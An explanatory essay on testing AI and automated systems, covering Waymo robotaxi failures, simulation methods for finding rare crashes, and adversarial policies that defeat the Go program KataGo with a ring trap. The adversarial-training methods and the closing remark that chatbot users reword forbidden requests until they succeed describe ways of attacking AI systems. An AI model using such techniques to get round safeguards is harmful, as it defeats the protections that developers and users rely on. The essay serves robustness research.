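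KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. He also said that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure doesn't count the times a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so it could look good even if the cars did this regularly.

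On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin again passed a stopped school bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. At 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, another car passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

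This time the person answered incorrectly after the software had stopped and sent the right question. The same thing seems to have happened two days later with a bus on a special-needs route, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case on 25 March.

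Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Five of the six vehicles that did so on 12 January were not Waymo's. School Transportation News reports that the Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before it put cameras on its buses. Waymo's 19 is far fewer, but Waymo also has a tiny share of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each group came upon a stopped bus, which these figures don't include.

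In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

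Eight months without a citation is encouraging, and the later changes may well have worked. But there are other possible explanations. Schools close for much of the summer, so the cars met fewer buses. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, and somebody who follows it up. To assess the claim, we would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo cars have met since March. We could then use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

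### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed down but did not stop when it came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and that regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same bad weather, whereas human drivers misjudge floods individually.

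Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather and changed their maps on the day of the incident. It nevertheless paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The freeway problems followed a similar course. In the spring of 2026 Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones, and NHTSA warned that the software might let them continue there at speed. Waymo suspended freeway rides, issued a recall in June and made changes. On 5 November three robotaxis entered a construction closure near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department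 of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The published comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not have included any that happened on freeways.

These failures don't refute the lower average crash rate. If a robotaxi had hit a child beside a school bus, or another car had run into a robotaxi stalled at a dark traffic light, Waymo's figures would already include the crash. In January 2026, a robotaxi braking from 17 miles an hour did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and her minor injuries are enough for it to count as an injury crash. Someone crossing Phoenix has good reason to choose a robotaxi over an average human driver. A fire chief planning for an earthquake needs other figures, such as how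 many cars would stop at once and how long it would take to move them.

### What Waymo could have tested beforehand

Developers can foresee power cuts, floods, roadworks and school buses. Missy Cummings, a former adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Smith points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for such emergencies. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, suggested mock disaster drills with city officials.

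Independent testers have shown that checking a system against a fixed list of driving skills can reveal serious weaknesses before deployment. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 skills they checked and crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Waymo's system is far better, so an equally general test might have found nothing wrong with it.

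The details of the test would have mattered more than its subject. The faulty software would have passed a track test that ended once the robotaxi stopped for a parked school bus, because the error came afterwards. Testers would have had to keep the trial running until the bus withdrew its stop arm. No test of the software alone would have revealed the January failure, because a remote worker made the mistake. In the queue example, a rehearsal with 100 crossings an hour would have shown no delay, so testers would have had to raise the load until the system broke.

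Such tests are easier to write after the event, and the list of foreseeable troubles is long. Waymo says it checks every new software version against a set of safety criteria before release. A more serious criticism is that school-bus violations, flooded streets and construction zones all caused trouble again after Waymo had introduced a remedy or restriction, when it already knew what to test.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should decide whether a company keeps operating once its cars are proven to break the rules. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, about eight hours a day, but Waymo refused. In California, the DMV has made the decision for freeways, and Waymo must show that its corrections work before its driverless cars can return to them.

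## Searching simulations for rare crashes

A simulation lets developers repeat a dangerous situation millions of times without hurting anyone. But in a realistic simulation, serious failures are as rare as they are in life, so nearly every run ends without one. Researchers have therefore developed ways to steer simulations towards failures, and have used these methods to test ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and the software of self-driving cars and trucks.

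### The cost of random simulation

In plain random simulation, or Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws the traffic and other people's behaviour at their natural frequencies, and testers count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and chance makes that count vary by about √(np). The typical relative error of the estimated failure rate is therefore

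√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

Estimating a failure rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that means about 100 million runs, and the estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. To be 95% sure of landing within 10%, testers would need about 384 million runs.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours to run a commercial self-driving truck's software 2,000 times. At that speed, 100 million runs would take about 150 years.

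### Importance sampling

Testers who use importance sampling correct for the extra dangerous cases by giving each failure a weight. Let P(x) be the real probability of a scenario x, and q(x) the probability with which the testers draw it. Each failure counts as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that failed.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits one in ten of them. The true crash rate is one in a million trips. The testers simulate 2,000 trips and put the pedestrian in half of them. About 100 trips end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is

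100 × 0.00002 / 2,000 = 0.000001,

which is correct, with a typical error of about 10%. Random simulation would need 50,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

The estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can cause a failure, but in practice this is not enough.

### A confident underestimate

Suppose the car has a second weakness that the testers don't know about. On one trip in 50,000, a cyclist comes the wrong way down the street, and the car hits one in five of these cyclists. That adds four crashes per million trips, so the true rate is five per million.

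In the testers' simulation, the cyclist can appear only in the 1,000 trips without the pedestrian, and only at the natural frequency. The chance of at least one cyclist crash in those trips is 0.4%. In the other 99.6% of experiments, the testers report a rate of about one in a million with an error of about 10%, although the true rate is five times as high. In the remaining 0.4%, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about one in a thousand. The average over all possible experiments is correct, but almost every experiment gives a rate that is much too low.

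Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen in a very simple case. A system fails when one normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and the testers sample only around the high end. If failures occur above 5 and below −4.5 standard deviations, for instance, the estimate would settle near 0.3 in a million, while the true rate is 3.7 in a million. Testers usually check how much the weighted results vary from run to run, but that check would look reassuring because the low failures never appear in the sample.

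The rule of three gives a cruder check. In the cyclist example, 1,000 ordinary trips without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 3 in 1,000 on such trips. That limit is 3,000 times the reported rate, so the small error margin depends entirely on the assumption that pedestrians are the only danger.

Missing a kind of failure matters only if it is common enough to change the total. If wrong-way cyclists caused one crash in a billion trips, leaving them out would lower the estimate by 0.1%. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues for this reason that the standard mathematical criteria for a good sampling distribution can be too strict. But testers who have never seen a kind of failure cannot know how common it is.

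One remedy is to sample more widely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports an example with three separate failure regions, in which a method that rarely sampled far from its centre missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. A method that produced more extreme samples did better. Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a neural network to draw a deliberately wide boundary around all the scenarios that might fail, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. The result may be too high, but it should not be too low, provided that making a dangerous scenario more extreme never makes it safe. Real traffic can break that condition, because a car that cuts in very sharply may be past before there is anything to hit.

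### Adaptive stress testing

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems monitor nearby traffic and tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system airliners already carried. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for encounters in which prototypes of ACAS X would still fail. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

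Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure, without estimating how often failures occur. It works as follows:

1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses that are likely to bring them close together.
2. At each time step, a search algorithm picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator. The seed determines what the pilots do next when they are not following an instruction.
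3. ACAS X responds as it would in flight. The simulator reports how likely the pilots' manoeuvres were, how close the aircraft came and whether they had a near-collision.
4. The algorithm converts this into a reward, starts the encounter again and uses what it has learned to choose better seeds.

The reward has three parts. At every step, the algorithm receives the logarithm of the likelihood of that step's events. At the end, it receives a bonus if there was a near-collision, and otherwise loses points in proportion to the smallest distance between the aircraft. The distance penalty helps it distinguish an attempt that nearly worked from one that was far off. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's likelihood, so among paths that end in a near-collision, the most likely one gets the highest reward. Without the likelihood term, the algorithm could use any manoeuvre, much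 as an opponent trained to beat Go programs can play any legal move.

To decide which seed to try next, the algorithm builds a tree of the choices it has already made. For each known choice it calculates

Q + c × √(ln N / m),

where Q is the average reward that followed, N is the number of visits to that point in the encounter, and m is the number of times it tried this choice. The second term favours choices that the algorithm has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. As visits accumulate, it also adds new seeds. It never needs to see inside the software, which was essential here because the FAA had supplied ACAS X only as a compiled program.

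### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18. They found 25 in 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation given the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The encounters began on dangerous courses, and the search algorithm then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to make things worse, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

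Many of the failures involved bad timing. In one encounter, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb away from another aircraft. The simulated pilot took five seconds to respond, and in that time the two aircraft swapped altitudes, so he climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilot again took time to respond, and the near-collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures required very fast turns, or a pilot who first manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues considered most of these extremely unlikely in practice.

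A more important failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs about which aircraft should climb and which should descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they move around it. In this encounter all three received conflicting messages, so all three held the same vertical speed and converged. By the simulator's measure of likelihood, this path was billions of times as likely as another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was caught between two others. The ACAS X developers confirmed the coordination problem, which they already knew about, and the teams behind both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

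The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters and searched for cases in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X gives its instructions later, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In larger simulation studies that they cite, ACAS X cut the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% and issued about half as many alerts. Those averages are good reasons to prefer ACAS X, but they don't show the kind of encounter it handles worse than the older system, TCAS.

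The search found no near-collisions in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether near-collisions were impossible in these cases or the algorithm missed them.

### Training simulated traffic to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a neural network to design the sampling distribution for importance sampling. In their simulation, surrounding cars mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network gives one of them a learned probability of doing something dangerous, such as cutting in. The importance weights then correct for how much more often this happens in the simulation than in real traffic.

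Training such a network is difficult because ordinary driving data contain almost no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed every moment when a crash was not imminent and joined the remaining moments together. For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, they discarded 99.8% of the time steps. They called the method dense reinforcement learning because the remaining data were dense with useful information.

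In ordinary simulated traffic, the tested car crashed on about 0.16 drives per million. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. In the trained traffic, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often, and 91,000 drives were enough, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of drives didn't fall by the full factor of 20,000 because the weights differ between crashes, so the same precision took about 290 crashes instead of 30. Across the highway simulations, the method needed roughly 900 to 2,300 times fewer tests.

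To check the results, the researchers also ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and, within the precision of the test, on the types and severity of crashes. At the measured rate, though, the ordinary drives would have produced only about 37 crashes, which is enough for a rough check of the total but only a weak check of each of four crash types.

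A variant of the method used the network's latest traffic to collect further training data. Crashes became much more frequent as training went on, which looked like progress, but the crash rate estimated from this traffic was too low. The researchers could tell because they had the brute-force result for comparison. That comparison is not possible for a system so safe that nobody can run enough ordinary simulations to measure its crash rate.

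They then drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. The car ran Autoware, the open-source system that later did badly in a test of driving skills. The estimates reached the chosen precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an expected 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic, which is the source of the claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster. The track results show that the method works with a real car's steering and braking, but they don't show that the crash rates are right, because no one could drive 20 million track tests to check them. Because the traffic was virtual, the tests also reveal little about whether the car's sensors would have noticed real vehicles.

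### A truck that random simulation could not crash

Much of the early work tested simple driving programs that crash often. Warner and colleagues tested the driving software of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway while the search algorithm adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position.

They compared random simulation, adaptive stress testing and a newer method called diffusion-based failure sampling. The newer method starts from random sensor errors, keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other car, trains a generative model to produce more like them, and repeats.

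| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The collision rates measure how well each search works and are almost useless for judging how safe the truck is. In preliminary trials of adaptive stress testing, changing only the learning rate, which sets how fast the algorithm adjusts, moved the collision rate between 3% and 96%.

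Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little computation, but nearly all followed one pattern. Although it is designed to find the most likely failure, it added sensor errors that the collisions did not require, which made its failures less likely than those the diffusion method found. The diffusion method found fewer but more varied failures, with sensor errors about as likely as those in random simulation. The researchers classed five of its nine collisions as errors by the driving software. In the other four, the truck could not have braked hard enough.

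All these likelihoods depend on sensor errors that Warner and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They used a bell curve whose spread grows with distance, reaching 2 metres along the road for a car 50 metres ahead, and treated this as the worst performance allowed for an acceptable sensor. A sensor that meets this requirement should then be at least as safe as the simulated one.

That argument holds for the size of the errors but not for their timing. The simulation scores the error at each step as if it were independent of the others, but a badly aligned sensor errs in the same direction every time. If an error of at least one standard deviation to the left has a 16% chance at each step, the chance of ten in a row is about one in 100 million if the errors are independent, but could be as high as 16% if they share a cause. The collisions in this scenario required a leftward error, so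 assuming independence could make a plausible failure look almost impossible.

### A failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Suppose a car can crash in 10,001 ways. One has a probability of one in a billion per trip, and the other 10,000 each have a probability of one in ten billion. A perfect search for the most likely failure would find the one-in-a-billion crash. Fixing it would lower the total crash rate by only about 0.1%, because the other 10,000 have a combined probability of one in a million.

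| Method | Finding a failure | Finding the likeliest failure | Estimating the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | Slow if failures are rare | Tends to meet common failures first | Yes, with enough runs |
| Importance sampling | Fast where testers expect danger | Not its purpose | Yes, if it covers every important kind of failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | Often fast | Its purpose, but it can get stuck | No |
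| Diffusion-based sampling | Slower, but more varied | Finds likely failures without guaranteeing the likeliest | Not by itself |

Testers can combine the methods by first searching for as many kinds of failure as possible, then using importance sampling to concentrate on all of them. Arief and colleagues designed their method to start from failures found by any other technique. This reduces the risk of overlooking the cyclist, though nobody can be sure that the search has found every kind of failure.

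### Simulations that generate what the car sees

Older driving simulators use hand-built roads and programmed vehicles. Developers now also use *world models*, generative AI models that produce video of what a car's cameras would record. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the world model generates a view, the driving software plans a movement, and the world model generates the next view based on that movement. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi tests its driving software this way.

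In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo says the model can simulate events that a fleet would almost never record, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo's software had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of miles in simulation.

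World models learn mostly from recordings in which nothing goes wrong. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that even in the dangerous moments of these recordings, the drivers almost always avoid a crash. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents and gave two published world models, Vista and GEM, a frame from half a second to two seconds before each collision, along with the path of the car carrying the camera. The models often generated a future without a crash.

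A simulator with this fault would make driving software look safer than it is, and better sampling would not help, because importance weights correct only for how often the testers chose a scenario. If the simulator turns half of all crashes into near misses, the estimated crash rate will be half the true one, and the error margin will not reflect this bias. Realistic images don't rule out the fault. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists a benchmark that it summarizes as finding that visual quality is not the same as success at a task.

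The Wisconsin researchers trained a new model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and real accident footage, and gave more weight to errors in the areas around other road users. The new model predicted the collisions more faithfully. Because training on so many accidents might also lead a model to predict crashes that would not happen, they tested it on 150 clips of safe driving, 50 of them from the accident collection, and reported a relatively low rate of false collisions. They also recorded a van approaching a pedestrian dummy on a cart, and found that the model could help choose a safe path from the new footage without further training. A person drove the van at low speed, so the test did not show that the model could keep a car safe in traffic. Vista and GEM are research models, and the study did not test Waymo's.

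### How far real tests support the simulations

The results of all these methods are only as good as the simulator and its assumptions about what can go wrong. This is a smaller problem for individual failures than for failure rates, because engineers can examine a simulated crash, ask whether its events are possible, and try to reproduce it on a track. The coordination problem between three aircraft passed a similar check when the developers recognised it.

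A simulator can also make failures look rarer or more common than they are. The ACAS X simulator gave the aircraft perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed, which would hide some failures. But it left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft, so it made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft look more likely than they are. If the designers had adjusted ACAS X to prevent those failures, pilots would have received more unnecessary alerts to protect them from something that hardly ever happens.

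Failure rates have much less support. The aircraft encounters came from a statistical model based on a large amount of US radar data, so the simulated pilots flew as real ones do. But the near-collisions occurred only in simulation. Feng and colleagues compared their crash rates with other simulations, and Warner and colleagues did not examine how their simulator differs from real roads. The Wisconsin study compared simulations with real crashes and found that the existing world models did badly.

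A company with a large fleet could check its simulator more directly by comparing the crash rate it predicts with the rate on the road. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would allow a comparison to within about 15%, though they cover many versions of its software. Even a close match would support the simulator mainly for the kinds of crash that happen often enough to count, and only under the conditions it includes. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the surrounding vehicles, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenarios, but left out the weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. Even a realistic simulation of a single car could not have predicted the delays during the San Francisco blackout, when many robotaxis waited for the same remote staff.

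## Go programs: superhuman results and an opponent trained to beat them

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other and can capture stones by surrounding them. The best programs are far stronger than any professional. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat one of these programs in 97% of games, even though beginners can beat that opponent.

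### What the rating measures

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that learned only by playing against itself. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), it surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players.

The headline metric for Go players is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected chance of winning is

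1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the strongest KataGo network of the time had a rating of about 4,500 when it used a moderate amount of computation per move. The top human player was rated 3,845, so KataGo would be expected to beat that player in about 98% of games.

The researchers made that estimate without matches between KataGo and people. They started from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins, which are consistent with a true win rate as low as 83%, and added rating differences from games between programs. This works only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. The rating is also an average over the opponents KataGo played, mostly programs that had learned Go in much the same way.

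### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

KataGo combines a search with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search follows promising moves several turns ahead and corrects the estimate. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

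KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its network learns to propose the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winner. An idealised form of self-play leads, in theory, to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's network learns only from positions that its own games reach. The 2022 version had trained on about 57 million games, so a formation that occurs in one game in ten million would have appeared in about six of them. Both sides would also misjudge it in the same way, so neither would learn to exploit the mistake.

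### What the adversary may know, change and spend

A *threat model* states what an adversary may know and change, and what resources it may use. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. It could make only legal moves, and KataGo did not learn during the contest. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or about 10% by a later estimate.

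KataGo's average-case performance is its win rate over all the games it plays, so an opponent it rarely meets hardly affects that average. Its worst-case performance is its lowest win rate against any opponent the threat model allows. The threat model's spending limit matters because, without it, an attacker could train a stronger Go program, and losing to a better player would not reveal a specific weakness.

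### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a small adversary network by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. The adversary looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict the replies. A new network would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more before each move.

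A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It got KataGo to pass while a few stray stones still kept KataGo's territory from counting under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. This looks like a technicality because human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but KataGo had trained under those rules. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

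They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary with a different strategy. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it could still have saved a game it went on to lose. It chose a losing move every time.

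### The ring

Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. A group stays on the board as long as there is an empty point next to it. When the opponent fills the last such point, the whole group comes off. The adversary exploits this rule as follows:

1. It places a few stones that look doomed in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones join up into a closed ring.
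3. Over a hundred or more moves, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the last empty points and captures the ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

For most of this time KataGo could easily save itself, for instance by capturing the few stones inside the ring. Someone who has played for a few months might see the danger. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Until then, anyone monitoring the estimate would have seen steady, reassuring numbers.

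To check that the ring was the problem, the researchers changed the colour of a single stone in a real position to open the ring. This barely affected the true state of the game, but it drastically changed many KataGo versions' evaluations of the position. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare.

### Beaten by beginners, copied by an expert

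One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about the level of a novice. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe these three results, because Elo puts all players on a single scale.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone.

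The strategy also worked on other programs. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have since beaten several more programs. Training the first adversary required a lot of computing power and access to KataGo's network, but a good player who has seen the published games can use the strategy without either.

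### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. They checked each defended program against the original adversary, then trained a new adversary to beat it.

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo partly on games that started from positions containing rings. These made up 0.08% of its training games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting versions stopped losing to the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with the December 2023 version, and their adversary won 65%.

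They also found a weakness that did not involve rings. Another adversary led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did less well when KataGo searched more. Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 version, again with a ring.

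Over nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, trained specifically against it, still won more than half its games at 4,096 visits. The defensive training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The final version lost 66% of its games against the version from which the training had started, a difference of about 115 Elo points, so choosing by rating would have favoured the starting version even though it was easier to exploit.

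KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas and so might be bad at recognising a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program also lost to the ring attack, although they estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

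| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the trap (May 2024) | 0% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | A few percent at most | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | Not reported | 78% |

The first two defences made KataGo harder to beat. Without them, it lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% even at 10 million. A separate adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

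Because the weakness appeared in both kinds of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. They did not test this directly, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The newest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether today's versions still have the weakness. A current version could beat the published adversaries and still have it.

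### Why old attacks are a weak test

Suppose a defended program wins all 1,000 games against an old adversary. By the rule of three, it should lose fewer than about 0.3% of further games against that adversary. That limit does not apply to the next adversary, because it will be trained specifically to find what the defence missed.

The same thing has happened with image classifiers. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy under attack was lower than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points (reviewed in Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*).

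Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. They showed that an adversary trained with about 9% of KataGo's computing power could win 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits. The true minimum may be lower, since someone may find a method that needs less computing power. Still, reporting how much computing power testers used without beating a system is more informative than listing old attacks that no longer work. It also lets a buyer compare that amount with what a real attacker might use.

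They also propose judging a system by whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could reliably have avoided the failure. KataGo fails this test because an amateur can defend against the rings almost every time.

### A better average and a worse worst case

Training can improve robustness on average while making the worst case worse. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in image classifiers. They tested 16 models defended against small, deliberate changes to images, using nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. For every attack, they scored the model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a comparison model trained against that attack. The highest average score was 68%. The highest score on a model's worst attack was 3.3%, and the model with the best average was not among the top three for worst-attack scores.

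In a separate experiment, they tracked models during training. With more passes through the training data, the average score generally rose but the worst-case score fell. The fall came from one kind of attack, called elastic, which slightly warps the image. The worst-case score rose for every other kind. Stopping training when the average was highest would have produced a model with less protection against warping.

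Most of the models had been trained on few or none of the attacks, and all the images were small and came from a standard research dataset. The exact scores may therefore be a poor guide to current commercial systems. But Talluri still lists worst-case robustness against several kinds of attack as an open problem in 2026.

### When a weakness that only an adversary reaches matters

A Go player might object that these rings never arise in normal games, and the record supports this. Many amateurs and professionals have used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. This is fairly good evidence, because KataGo has been used in so much ordinary play and the sudden loss of a huge group is hard to overlook.

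The weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses KataGo to measure the tension in a position. The researchers tested this measure on games KataGo had played against itself and got stable results when they varied its search from 20 to 200 visits. Those games would rarely contain a ring, but a study of ordinary play doesn't need to cover rings.

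The objection fails once somebody gains from making the system lose. The cost of finding a weakness and the money each use brings in then matter more than how often the weakness appears by accident. The adversary that beat KataGo took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, which would cost about $53,000 at an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour. If a trading program had a similar weakness and lost $1,000 to the attacker each time, the attacker would recover that cost after about 54 uses. Someone who copied a published attack would have almost no costs to recover.

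The right test therefore depends on whether people are likely to try to make the system fail. Weather forecasts have no opponent, and few drivers try to make a robotaxi crash, so a search for likely failures in simulation suits those systems better than one that allows any move. But a loan applicant may gain by misleading a credit model, and chatbot users can keep rewording a forbidden request until it works. Wang and colleagues mention trading and self-driving cars as areas where similar failures could be dangerous, but their experiments cover only Go, and they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

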